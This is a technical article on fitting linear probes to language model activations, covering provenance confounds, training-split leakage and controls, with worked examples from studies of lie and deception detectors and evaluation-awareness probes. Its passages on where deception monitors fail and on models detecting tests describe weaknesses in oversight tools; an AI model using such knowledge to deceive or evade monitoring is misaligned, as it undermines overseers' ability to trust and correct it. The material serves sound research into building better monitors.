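# Probing language model activations across datasets: provenance confounds, training-split contamination and how to control them

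## What a probe measures and what changes when it is used on another dataset

A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to predict a property of the text the model is processing, such as a word's part of speech or whether a sentence is true. The technique dates from around 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on word vectors to see which grammatical and semantic properties the classifiers could recover. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces its spread to sentence representations, translation systems and image models. Much of the current interest comes from safety, because a probe that detected falsehood or deception could run alongside a model and flag suspect output.

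A monitor of that kind has to work on text its builders did not have when they fitted it. Researchers therefore often fit a probe on one dataset and apply it to another, but the resulting score is harder to interpret than it looks.

As a running example, suppose a researcher wants to detect the concept "this statement is false". Corpus A consists of labelled encyclopaedia sentences, half of which the researcher has altered to make them false. Corpus B consists of chat transcripts in which people and an assistant make claims in passing, with typos, hedges and jokes. The researcher fits a probe on A (the fitting corpus) and applies it to B (the scored corpus).

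Several studies have found linear structure in language models that separates true statements from false ones, so there is reason to expect that the probe will find something. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a one-layer toy model that develops such structure by itself. Their explanation is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so a model that separates true from false predicts the following text better.

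### From text to activations

Software splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, before a language model processes it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, which splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". Nearly all current models are Transformers, a type of neural network that learns by repeatedly predicting the next token and adjusting its parameters after each error. This training does not require anyone to label sentences as true or false.

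Inside the Transformer, the tokens pass through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token position has its own vector, usually a few thousand numbers long, and this vector is the activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the process as a running total. Leaving out some rescaling, the activations after layer ℓ are

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

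where attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately.

A model with 32 layers that reads a sentence of 20 tokens produces 640 vectors. A probe normally takes one vector per text, so the researcher has to choose a layer and a position, or combine several. The last token is a common choice because each position in these models draws only on itself and earlier tokens, so only the last one can reflect the whole sentence. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) used the last token, generally a punctuation mark, and took its vector from one layer or joined its vectors from all layers end to end. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, instead averaged the activations over all ordinary tokens in the text, which is called mean pooling.

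The choice of token matters more when there are two corpora. The last token is almost always a full stop in corpus A, but in corpus B it may be an emoji, half a word or the marker that ends a speaker's turn. The activations will therefore differ between the corpora, regardless of whether the statements are true.

### From an activation to a score

Write x for the activation. A linear probe computes the score

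w·x + b

that is, it multiplies each number in x by the matching number in w, adds up the products and then adds a constant b. The vector w is the direction along which the probe reads the concept. With falsehood as the positive label, a higher score means "more likely false".

Researchers obtain w in two common ways. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1 and searches for the w and b that give the correct labels of the training examples the highest probability, usually with a penalty on large weights. The other way needs no search. The researcher averages the activations of the false statements, averages those of the true statements, and subtracts:

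w = μ(false) − μ(true)

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) introduced this difference of class averages for true/false datasets and called it mass-mean probing. Suppose activations have only two dimensions and average (3, 1) for false statements and (1, 1) for true ones. Then w is (2, 0). The midpoint between the two averages has a dot product of 4 with w, so setting b to −4 puts the boundary there. A new activation (2.5, 4) scores 5 − 4 = 1, so the probe classifies the statement as false. The second coordinate doesn't affect the score because its weight in w is 0.

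The difference of averages and logistic regression can give different directions. The difference of averages depends only on the centres of the two classes, whereas logistic regression uses every training example and can separate the classes better when the centres are a poor guide (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2026). *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examined whether a model follows the system's instruction or the user's when they conflict. Both methods separated the two outcomes cleanly, yet the average absolute cosine between their directions was only 0.069, where 1 means the same line and 0 a right angle. Several directions can therefore separate the classes in one dataset, but they may not all do so in another.

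### Accuracy and AUROC

Four statements from corpus A, with invented scores, are enough to show the two usual measures.

| Statement | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The Danube flows into the Baltic Sea. | false | 3 |
| Copper is a gas at room temperature. | false | 1 |
| The Danube flows into the Black Sea. | true | 2 |
| Copper conducts electricity. | true | −1 |

Accuracy is the share of statements whose scores fall on the correct side of a cutoff. With the cutoff at zero, the probe classifies three of the four statements correctly and misclassifies a true statement about the Danube, so accuracy is 0.75.

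AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no cutoff. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Here, the false statement scores higher in three of the four pairs of one false and one true statement, so AUROC is also 0.75. The exception is the pair in which the false statement about copper as a gas scores 1 and the true statement about the Danube and the Black Sea scores 2. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed.

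Adding 5 to every score doesn't change their order, so AUROC stays at 0.75, but all four statements now score above zero and accuracy falls to 0.5. A difference between two corpora's average activations can shift scores by a constant in this way. This shift is called the offset, and it is why researchers who move a probe between corpora tend to report AUROC.

Cutoffs vary a good deal in practice. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) fitted probes that separate correct from incorrect answers to medical questions, then rewrote the same material in other styles. For one model, the best cutoff on the probe's probability ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across styles.

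### Decodability, transfer and level

Writers may cite a high probe score to support any of three claims: that the label can be decoded from activations on one dataset, that the same direction works on a second dataset, or that the second dataset contains more of the concept than the first. They often move from one claim to the next without the separate evidence each one needs.

Decodability is the most modest claim. It requires a good AUROC on held-out examples from the same dataset, and a baseline for comparison. For instance, when Mishra and colleagues trained a probe on shuffled labels, its AUROC dropped to 0.488, about chance.

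An AUROC of 1 doesn't show that a probe's score depends only on the label. Klein illustrates this with two scores. Let T be 1 for a false statement and 0 for a true one, and let N be 1 if the sentence has some other attribute, such as a negation, and 0 otherwise. The first score is T and the second is T + 0.5N. Under the second score, every false statement gets at least 1 and every true statement at most 0.5, so both scores separate the classes perfectly and have an AUROC of 1. But adding a negation raises the second score by 0.5 even when the sentence's truth value stays the same.

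High probe accuracy is also weak evidence about how a network organises a concept. In a simulation from *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026), a linear probe recovered the underlying factors almost perfectly from an untrained network with random weights, once the network was about 100 units wide. That work concerns vision, but Belinkov reports that probes in language research also recovered significant information from randomised models.

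Belinkov, crediting Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, also points out that researchers talk about tasks but work with finite datasets, which are imperfect proxies for those tasks. Corpus A, for example, is a set of encyclopaedia sentences that one researcher altered in one way, so a probe trained on it may learn that researcher's habits rather than falsehood in general. Belinkov noted in 2021 that the effect of the probing dataset's size and composition had received little study.

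This difficulty carries over when a probe is transferred to a second dataset. The researcher keeps w, the layer and the token position fixed from corpus A, applies the probe to statements from corpus B, and computes AUROC within B, which requires labels for those statements. The researcher must not refit the probe, because a new one trained on B would only show that falsehood is decodable there too, possibly along a different direction.

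Mishra and colleagues ran such a test on four open-weight models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Their probes, fitted on the exam dataset MedQA, averaged an AUROC of 0.775 on unseen MedQA questions. On average, AUROC fell by 0.03 on medical specialties absent from the probe's training set and by about 0.10 on new writing styles. It fell by 0.12 on MMLU-medical and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, two other sets of exam questions. On MedMCQA, the probes scored between 0.52 and 0.60, not far above chance. All three datasets consist of multiple-choice medical questions and would look like the same task to a casual reader. Rewriting MedMCQA questions in the MedQA format did not help. Mishra and colleagues suspect that the way the exam writers wrote the wrong answers is responsible, but they reach that explanation only by elimination.

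The claim about level, that chat transcripts (B) contain a larger share of false statements than encyclopaedia sentences (A), does not follow from a higher average probe score in B. Suppose that in A true statements score −1 and false ones +1, and half the statements are false, so the average is 0. In B, true statements score 2 and false ones 4, and only a tenth are false, so the average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2. The probe ranks statements perfectly within each corpus and transfers without loss, but B has the higher average despite its much smaller share of false statements.

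To support the claim, the researcher would have to show that the probe's scores mean the same thing on datasets A and B. At a minimum, true statements from A and B must receive similar scores, and so must false ones. The researcher could instead label a random sample of B and count the true and false statements, which is slower but answers the question without a probe.

### Two meanings of "training split"

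Every probing result involves two rounds of training, and "training data" can refer to the data used in either. Belinkov's notation distinguishes the original dataset, used to train the language model, from the probing dataset, used to train and test the probe. When a paper describes its test examples as "held out", it nearly always means held out from the probe's training, not necessarily from the language model's.

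The probe's own train-test split is flawed when related examples appear in both sets. If the sentence about the Danube and the Black Sea is in the training set and a paraphrase of it is in the test set, the probe can score well by detecting the topic or the phrasing. This is called split leakage, and it inflates the test result. The inflation disappears when the probe is tested on statements unrelated to its training examples. The researcher controls this split and can correct it.

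The language model's training data introduces a different problem. It very likely included the encyclopaedia sentences in corpus A but not the altered, false versions, which the researcher has only just written. If the model processes text it has seen many times differently from new text, as it may, the true and false halves of corpus A differ in familiarity as well as in truth. The probe can then use familiarity to achieve an excellent AUROC, even on a test set that shares no sentence, paraphrase or topic with its training set. Splitting the probe's data differently cannot change a text's training membership, which is whether the text was in the language model's own training data. In corpus B, true and false remarks may be equally new to the model, in which case familiarity no longer helps the probe separate them.

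### Whether the model uses the information

Belinkov notes that the model and the probe learn in two separate steps, and that a good probe establishes a correlation between activations and a property without showing that the model uses the property in its predictions. He reviews early attempts to test for such use, which had mixed results. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe's gradients to adjust a model's activations, and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects. But when Elazar and colleagues removed properties that probes could read easily, the model's performance did not necessarily suffer much.

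*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) advises using probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network matter for a concept, then testing those hypotheses by changing the activations and observing the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applied such a test to a true/false probe. The features most closely aligned with the probe's direction were a poor guide to what drove the model's behaviour. Choosing features by both their alignment and how active they were flipped that behaviour nearly three times as often as choosing them by alignment alone.

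Probes can also fail to recover information from activations that affect a model's output. In a study of vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) identified positions in the middle layers where probes recovered little about the count but swapping the activations changed the model's answer. A weak probe therefore doesn't prove that the information is missing. Barez and colleagues list inferring this as an inappropriate use of probing, along with judging a model's safety from probing results, but they accept probes for early detection and triage before further analysis.

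A correlation may be enough for a probe used as a monitor. If the activations that accompany false statements in the encyclopaedia also accompany them in the chats, the probe is useful whether or not the model relies on those activations. Sharkey and colleagues accept this if the correlation also holds in the data the probe will run on. They warn that spurious correlations are easy to find because activations have so many dimensions, and they recommend testing probes on data from outside the fitting distribution, varied along the dimensions that matter for the task.

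## Choosing texts so that their source does not give away the label

Suppose the researcher now fits a single probe on corpora A and B together. This time most of the encyclopaedia sentences in A are true and most of the chat statements in B are false.

| Source | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (encyclopaedia) | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| B (chat) | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Both | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

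Suppose corpus A contains 800 true and 200 false statements, and corpus B contains 200 true and 800 false ones. The pooled dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements, but a classifier that uses only the source can still reach 80% accuracy by labeling everything from A true and everything from B false. Such a link between label and provenance (where a text came from) is a provenance confound.

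For any number of sources, we can do the same calculation by adding up the largest count in each row and dividing by the total. If every source has equal numbers of two labels, the result is 50%. If each source has only one label, the result is 100%, and we cannot tell from a good score on the pooled data whether the probe detects falsehood or chat.

Testing within each corpus helps if the researcher measures AUROC rather than accuracy. The source-only classifier is still 80% accurate within A, because 80% of the statements there are true, but its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives them all the same score.

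In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a dataset with one label per source. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks (standard test sets for language models), one for deductive, one for inductive and one for abductive reasoning. Their probe identified the type of reasoning from a model's activations with 100% accuracy. A probe for the benchmark was necessarily just as accurate, because each type of reasoning came from a different benchmark.

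Sahoo and colleagues then removed the part of the activations that they could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. The probe's accuracy fell to about chance, and they concluded that it had detected format. The fall cannot establish this, because when label and source coincide, removing information about the source also removes information about the label, whatever the probe was using. They acknowledge that the procedure may discard genuine signal.

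### What provenance consists of

Two sources usually differ in several ways at once. Any of these differences can become linked to the label when a researcher pools datasets.

| Part of provenance | How it can become linked to the label |
|---|---|
| Format | True statements are plain sentences, while false ones come from multiple-choice tests |
| Length | False statements come with an explanation and run longer |
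| Topic | Most true statements are about geography, most false ones about medicine |
| Language | One label comes mainly from an English corpus, the other from a German one |
| Date | True statements come from an old encyclopaedia, false ones from recent posts |
| Generating model | One model wrote the honest replies, another the deceptive ones |
| System prompt | An instruction to lie precedes every false reply |
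| Human or model authorship | People wrote the true statements, and a model wrote the false versions |

Date also affects whether the language model saw a text in training, which needs its own controls.

The generating model is easy to overlook because replies from different models can look alike to a reader. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave five chat models the same prompts and trained a text classifier to identify which model wrote each response. It was right on 97.1% of unseen responses, against 20% by chance. When they removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words, accuracy was still 88.9%, so word choice alone was enough to identify the model for most responses.

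The system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation, can give away the label even when one model writes all the texts. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected truthful answers from three models in their default assistant role, and false answers to the same questions from the same models in roles such as flat-earther or medieval physician. In this form of the dataset, the system prompt predicts the label perfectly. They report that the training data for several earlier lie-detection probes has the same flaw, and that sometimes the system prompt is the only difference between the honest and deceptive examples.

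Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested how well probes fitted on instructed deception detect uninstructed deception. In the instructed dataset, the system prompt told the model to be honest or to deceive, and that instruction set the label. In the uninstructed dataset, the scenario only gave the model an incentive to deceive, and a second model judged the replies. A probe fitted on instructed replies had an AUROC of 1.000 on unseen instructed replies. On uninstructed replies, the best instructed probe reached 0.918, while a probe fitted on uninstructed replies reached 0.981.

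Much of the signal therefore carried over. Luikham's probes were far worse at identifying the type of deception. Probes fitted on instructed replies recognised 16% of uninstructed fabrications, compared with 100% of instructed ones. These results come from only one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) describes a related failure, in which some probes detected whether the prompt called for deception, not whether the model had deceived. Such a probe could still be useful for flagging deceptive instructions, but it would need to be described as doing that.

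### A study of nine learner corpora

In many pooled datasets, the label is less closely tied to the source than in these examples. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) tried to predict language learners' proficiency from their writing. They used 6,049 texts from nine corpora in seven languages: Arabic, Czech, English, Estonian, German, Italian and Portuguese. The labels were levels on the Common European Framework of Reference, from A1 for beginners to C2, with C1 and C2 merged.

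The levels were unevenly spread across the corpora. In the Italian corpus, 775 of 806 texts were at A2 or B1. In one of the two English corpora, 373 of 488 were at B2 or above. A probe could therefore rule out the highest levels for a text just by detecting that it was in Italian.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan took activations from seven embedding models with 0.3 billion to 8 billion parameters. Embedding models turn a text into a vector for search and comparison. On every fifth layer, they fitted linear, ordinal and logistic regression probes and two small neural networks, one predicting a number and the other a class. They also trained a baseline on text length, average sentence length and average word length.

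They ran an in-distribution test on a random fifth of the pooled texts, with the levels in the same proportions as in the whole pool. For the out-of-distribution test, they withheld each of the nine corpora from training in turn and tested on it. They measured agreement with the true levels using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It weights each error by the square of its distance, so predicting B2 for an A1 text counts nine times as much as predicting A2.

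| Quadratic weighted kappa | In-distribution | Withheld corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all probes | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Baseline on three length features | 0.446 | 0.336 |

The probes' scores fell by about 35%, and their lead over the baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. More complex probes did not solve the problem. The best in-distribution score, 0.740, came from a neural network on an 8-billion-parameter model, but the same combination scored only 0.473 on withheld corpora, even at its best layer. A plain linear regression on a 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 0.520.

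Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan think the probes had learned properties of the corpora, such as language and topic. Exams often set a different writing task for each level, so a text's topic can reveal its level. Two findings fit this explanation. On withheld corpora, predictions were spread more evenly across the levels than the true labels were. In the only results they broke down by corpus, which cover one probe on one model, final-layer scores were lowest on Estonian and Arabic, the only non-Indo-European languages in the study.

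The evidence is indirect, however, because the experiments did not vary language or topic while holding proficiency constant. Withholding the Estonian corpus also removes all the Estonian from training, so a probe could fail there because the language is new to it, even if it never used language as a shortcut. The labels could also be a cause, since a B1 in one corpus may not mean the same proficiency as a B1 in another. Some corpora have labels averaged from three people's ratings, one has labels based on crowdsourced comparisons, and another uses the level of the course the learner attended.

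The row-by-row calculation also suggests that corpus identity is only part of the explanation. Guessing the most common level in each corpus is right for 38% of the texts, compared with 34% for guessing the most common level overall. Links between topic and level within each corpus could matter more, and a table of level against corpus would not show them.

### Designs that break the link, and their costs

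The simplest remedy is to take equal numbers of texts with each label from every source. In the opening example, the researcher could keep 200 true and 200 false statements from each corpus. Guessing the label from the source would then be right only 50% of the time, but 1,200 of the 2,000 statements would go unused.

Using a single source for both labels avoids this waste, but the probe may then work only on that source. This risk varies by concept. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on other kinds. On model-written text, the median AUROC was 0.98 for detecting high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for replies that follow the user's instruction. On the existing datasets that Checkervarty used for comparison, it was 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59. One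 source may be enough for the high-stakes concept, but it clearly isn't for instruction following.

If a source contains only texts with one label, the researcher has to create texts with the other. Von Klinski and colleagues did this by placing both answers to a question after the same role-play prompt, so that the assistant's truthful answer also appeared as a flat-earther's reply. The prompt no longer predicted the label. But the truthful answer was now unlikely in context, contradicted the character's beliefs and did not follow the prompt, so the control introduced new correlations with the label in the opposite direction. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed in this setting.

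To find out why, von Klinski and colleagues built three datasets in which truth conflicts with one of these other properties. In one, the model must put its answer to an addition problem in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)" and the wrong one as "[11]", so only the false answer follows the instruction. Every earlier probe failed on at least one of the three datasets.

Matched pairs give tighter control. The researcher writes two texts that differ in the concept and as little else as possible, such as "The Danube flows into the Black Sea" and "The Danube flows into the Baltic Sea". Three of Checkervarty's four test sets for harmful replies pair a harmful and a harmless reply to the same prompt, so a probe that detects only the prompt's topic scores at chance. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) trained its toxicity probe on toxic sentences paired with their detoxified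 versions.

Pairs take work to produce and check. For harmfulness and instruction following, Checkervarty required two language models to agree with the intended label and verified 30–40% of those samples by hand. Pairs also control only for the features that both texts share. If an editor always makes a sentence false by inserting a less common place name, a probe can identify the false sentence in every pair by the rarity of the name.

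A factorial design includes every combination of label and source feature, in equal numbers. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) uses one to examine probes meant to detect when a model is being tested. Researchers usually fit these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova first matched the two groups by length, since the median benchmark prompt had 248 characters and the median user request had 113. She sorted the benchmark prompts into 30 length bands and drew an equal number of user requests for each band.

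She then added the two missing combinations: user requests rewritten as benchmark questions, and conversational prompts from a dialogue test. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as "evaluation" at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Prompts | Correct label | Usual training | Training on all four combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
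| Conversational test prompts | evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary user requests | deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

With the usual training, the probe's predictions matched the prompts' format almost perfectly. Training on all four combinations of format and purpose removed most of the errors, but it is less clear what the new probe detects. Both sets of deployment prompts, but neither set of evaluation prompts, came from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations, so a probe that recognised ShareGPT's topics would produce much the same results.

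Each additional two-way feature doubles the number of combinations, so a two-way label and five such features give 64. At 100 texts per combination, that requires 6,400 texts. Some combinations are very rare in natural text. Devbunova could rewrite only requests that suited a benchmark format, and used the first turn of a dialogue in place of a conversational test.

Researchers can also have one model rewrite every text in a common style. This removes obvious differences in layout but leaves many signs of the original source. Sun and colleagues had another model paraphrase the responses of their five chat models, then trained a new classifier on the paraphrases. It still identified the original model 91.4% of the time. With summaries instead of paraphrases, accuracy fell to 58.1%, still well above chance. Summarizing may also remove the detail that made a statement false.

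Rewriting also leaves traces in the text. When Devbunova used the model DeepSeek-V3 to turn user requests into multiple-choice questions, the model sometimes added answers. The probe trained in the usual way called 55–70% of these rewrites "evaluation" before she removed the added answers and 94–95% afterwards, so the answers had masked part of the effect of the format. If researchers rewrite only the texts with one label, traces of the rewriting can give away that label, so they should put texts with both labels through the same process.

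Another option is to vary the style instead of making it uniform. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports that probes fitted on neutrally worded examples failed when the style changed, and that adding four styles to the training data was enough for them to work on unseen styles. Each style must occur with both labels, or it becomes another clue to the label.

### Text the model did not write

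Researchers who want to monitor a model's replies have to choose a source for the training examples. The monitored model generates on-policy text itself. Off-policy text comes from elsewhere, such as another model or a human author, and the researcher runs it through the monitored model to obtain activations. Off-policy text is often the only practical choice, because a model may rarely deceive anyone while the researcher is collecting data.

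Off-policy text creates a provenance confound when it is more common under one label than the other. If the monitored model writes the honest replies and another model writes the deceptive ones, the probe can learn to detect whether the text resembles the monitored model's own output. If one author writes both, authorship no longer predicts the label, though the activations may still differ from those produced when the monitored model itself deceives. On-policy text can still contain other confounds. Von Klinski and colleagues used only answers that the models had generated themselves, but the system prompt still gave away the label.

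Kirch and colleagues (2026), whose results Checkervarty summarises, found that the way researchers generate training examples matters most for behaviours defined by the intent behind a response, and less for those visible in the wording. This is a problem for deception, which depends on intent, because the same false sentence can be a lie or an honest mistake. They treat a change of domain as a further obstacle, and conclude that overcoming it may require much more varied training data.

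Checkervarty's results also show how much the range of training examples matters. Four models, none of them the model being probed, wrote the training conversations. When the instructions given to those four models only defined "follows the user's instruction", the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.71 on the test sets, even with 590 examples. Probes trained directly on the test sets, with cross-validation, reached 0.98, so the concept was readable from the activations and the shortfall came from the training examples. The experiment has no on-policy version of the same material, so it doesn't separate the effect of authorship from the effect of missing kinds of conversation.

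### Predicting the source before fitting the probe

Before fitting a probe for the concept, the researcher should check how easily a classifier can identify the source. Sahoo and colleagues recommend reporting this accuracy next to the probe's own. The audit has four steps:

1. Record the source of every text, including its generating model and system prompt, and count the labels in each source. The row-by-row calculation then gives the accuracy available from the source alone.
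2. Take activations from the layer and token position that the probe will use. Train the same type of classifier on them to predict the source, with equal numbers of texts per source, and test it on unseen texts.
3. Repeat this among the true statements only, and then among the false ones only.
4. Compare each result with chance, which is 50% for two equally common sources and 20% for five. Training on shuffled source names should give about the same figure, and if it doesn't, the test itself has a fault.

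The third step avoids mistaking the detection of falsehood for the detection of source. In the opening example, a perfect detector of falsehood could predict the source 80% of the time by assigning every false statement to B and every true one to A. Within a single label, it would give the same output for every statement and so could not distinguish the sources.

Source classifiers usually score well above chance. A high score is a warning that the activations contain a shortcut, but the shortcut can improve the probe's score only if the source is also linked to the label. If every source contains equal numbers of true and false statements, knowing the source doesn't help to tell true from false, even if a classifier can identify the source every time. Where the link exists, the probe may still rely mostly on the concept. In the opening example, the source alone gives only 80% accuracy, so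 a probe with 95% accuracy must also be using something else.

A low score from the source classifier does not rule out a confound either. The classifier can only detect the kinds of source that the researcher recorded, and the researcher may have recorded the dataset but not the exam task or the editor.

When the audit gives a warning, the most informative texts are those whose label is unusual for their source. In the opening example, these are the 200 false statements in A and the 200 true ones in B. A probe that detects only the source gets all 400 wrong, while one that detects only falsehood is as accurate on them as on the other 1,600.

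## Splitting examples so that the test set is new to the probe

The usual way to split the chosen texts into training and test sets is to shuffle the rows and put, say, 80% of them in training. This is sound if the rows are unrelated, but many probing datasets contain related rows by design, and a random split then causes split leakage. In a dataset of matched pairs, "The Danube flows into the Black Sea" may end up in the training set and "The Danube flows into the Baltic Sea" in the test set. The second sentence counts as held out, although it differs from a training sentence by a single word.

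### Which rows are related

The effect of a relation depends partly on whether the related rows have the same label.

| Relation | Example | Labels of the related rows |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast pair | A true statement and its altered, false version | Opposite |
| Same question | Ten answers by one model to one question | Often the same |
| Same person or entity | Several questions about one scientist | Mixed |
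| Same template or rule | Arithmetic problems that differ only in their numbers | Depends on the design |
| Same document | Activations at successive tokens of one text | Usually the same |
| Same text in two datasets | A question that two benchmarks took from one collection | Usually the same |

When a dataset consists of token activations, it is easy to overlook how many rows come from the same text. Taking an activation at every token of 1,000 chat transcripts, each 200 tokens long, gives 200,000 rows but only 1,000 texts. A random split by row puts practically every transcript in both the training and test sets. Because activations from the same transcript have a lot in common, the probe can then score well by recognising transcripts from training.

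Datasets with different names can also share texts. For instance, NQ-Open and NQ-Swap both draw on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. A researcher who fits a probe on one and tests it on the other may be testing it on questions it was fitted on.

If each row goes to training independently with probability p, a group of m related rows ends up on both sides of the split with probability 1 − p^m − (1 − p)^m. With p = 0.8, that is 32% for a pair and 89% for a group of ten. The figure for pairs understates the problem, because most of the remaining pairs are entirely in training. Of the paired rows that reach the test set, 80% have their partner in training.

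### Why leakage can raise or lower a score

A simplified model shows what a related training row does to a test score. Suppose each activation is the sum of two parts:

x = s + y·t

Here the vector s represents what the members of a pair share, such as the Danube and the phrasing. The vector t represents the truth value, with y = +1 for a false statement and −1 for a true one. We also assume that the shared parts of different pairs are at right angles to one another and to t, and we write S² and T² for the squared lengths of s and t.

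The researcher fits the probe by taking the difference between the average activations of the two classes on n training rows, half of them false. This difference is proportional to the sum of the false statements' activations minus the sum of the true statements' activations. Multiplying a test statement's score by its label y then gives a positive number if the probe classifies the statement correctly and a negative number if not.

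| Related row in the training set | Score × y |
|---|---|
| None | nT² |
| Near-copy with the same label | nT² + S² |
| Near-copy with the opposite label | nT² − S² |

Suppose T² is 1, S² is 500 and there are 400 training rows. An unrelated statement gets 400, which is correct. A statement whose partner is in training gets 400 − 500 = −100, which is wrong. The direction therefore fails on every topic with one statement in training, even though it classifies every new topic correctly. With 2,000 training rows, the second value becomes 2,000 − 500 = 1,500, which is correct.

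Real activations are noisier than those in this model, and logistic regression can fit the quirks of individual rows more closely than a difference of averages does. Still, the model suggests that leakage does the most harm when the training set is small, the concept's signal is weak and the related rows are very similar.

### Pairs with opposite labels

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) documents both kinds of error as it corrects its own earlier results. Kirin fitted probes on the activations of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a model that runs its layers four times for each token, to tell which of two replies a person preferred. The data come from HH-RLHF, a set of paired conversations that are identical up to the final reply. The third version of the paper, dated November 2026, withdraws two accuracies reported in the first.

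| Probe, final pass through the layers | Version 1, split by row | Version 3, split by pair |
|---|---|---|
| On the difference between the two replies | 84.5% | 61.5% |
| On each reply separately | 21.75% | 54.9% |

The first probe took as input the difference Δ between the activations of the preferred and rejected replies. Each pair supplied two rows, +Δ and −Δ, with opposite labels. Since the probe had no constant term, w·(−Δ) = −(w·Δ). If +Δ was in the training set and −Δ in the test set, a probe that had fitted +Δ correctly was bound to be right about −Δ, so in this case leakage raised accuracy.

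The second probe labelled each reply as preferred or rejected. In version 1, 74% of the test replies had a partner in the training set that came from almost the same conversation but had the opposite label. The probe tended to give the test reply its partner's label, which was wrong, so accuracy fell far below the 50% expected by chance.

Version 1 treated the gap between 84.5% and 21.75% as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies rather than as a property of each reply. In version 3, when both probes rank the same held-out pairs, they score 61.5% and 60.8%, a difference that Kirin cannot distinguish from zero. Most of version 1's evidence for its claim came from the leaky split.

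The fall from 84.5% to 61.5% reflects other differences between the versions as well as leakage. Version 1's probe used 1,000 examples, while version 3's had 32,000 training pairs. The versions also truncate long conversations differently. Version 2 kept the first 384 tokens, so 615 of the 8,000 held-out pairs lost the only part in which their replies differed. Version 3 keeps the last 384 tokens and also gives half credit for ties. Kirin found no record of how version 1 truncated conversations. With a split by pair and activations from all four passes, accuracy was 56.5% in version 2 and 60.6% in version 3. The changes to truncation and ties therefore account for a rise of about four points between those two versions, whereas accuracy fell from version 1 to version 3.

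Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, reports a similar reversal with little else changed. Yen trained a probe on data from NQ-Swap to detect when a passage contradicts what the model has memorised. NQ-Swap replaces the answer in a passage with another of the same type, such as one person's name with another's. Each example supplied one version with the conflict and one without, for 852 activations in total. At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, held-out accuracy was 0.244 with a random split by row and 0.56 with a split that kept both versions of each example together.

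The corrected value shows that layer 8 carries little information about the conflict, whereas accuracy at the best layer was about 0.88. The layer 8 result fits the simplified model, in which the shared content determines the score when the signal is weak. A researcher who saw only the uncorrected value of 0.244 might have concluded that layer 8 encodes the conflict strongly but with the sign reversed.

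### Shared questions and shared people

When related rows tend to have the same label, leakage produces a good score that doesn't look suspicious. In *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) measured this effect on detectors of factual errors. They generated ten answers to every question and labelled each as correct or wrong. They then split the data in two ways, by question, so that all ten answers stayed together, and by answer. Both tests used 75% of the data for training, with the same answers, labels, features and training procedure.

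By the formula above, about 94% of questions should have answers on both sides of a split by answer. The actual figure was between 92.6% and 95.7%. The table gives AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for two of the detectors, HARP and LOTUS. HARP is an existing method that applies a small neural network to selected directions in the final layer. LOTUS, the paper's own method, compresses activations from nine layers and classifies them with a random forest.

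| Dataset and detector | Split by answer | Split by question |
|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open, HARP | 0.810 | 0.677 |
| NQ-Open, LOTUS | 0.911 | 0.793 |
| TriviaQA, HARP | 0.925 | 0.888 |
| TriviaQA, LOTUS | 0.941 | 0.917 |

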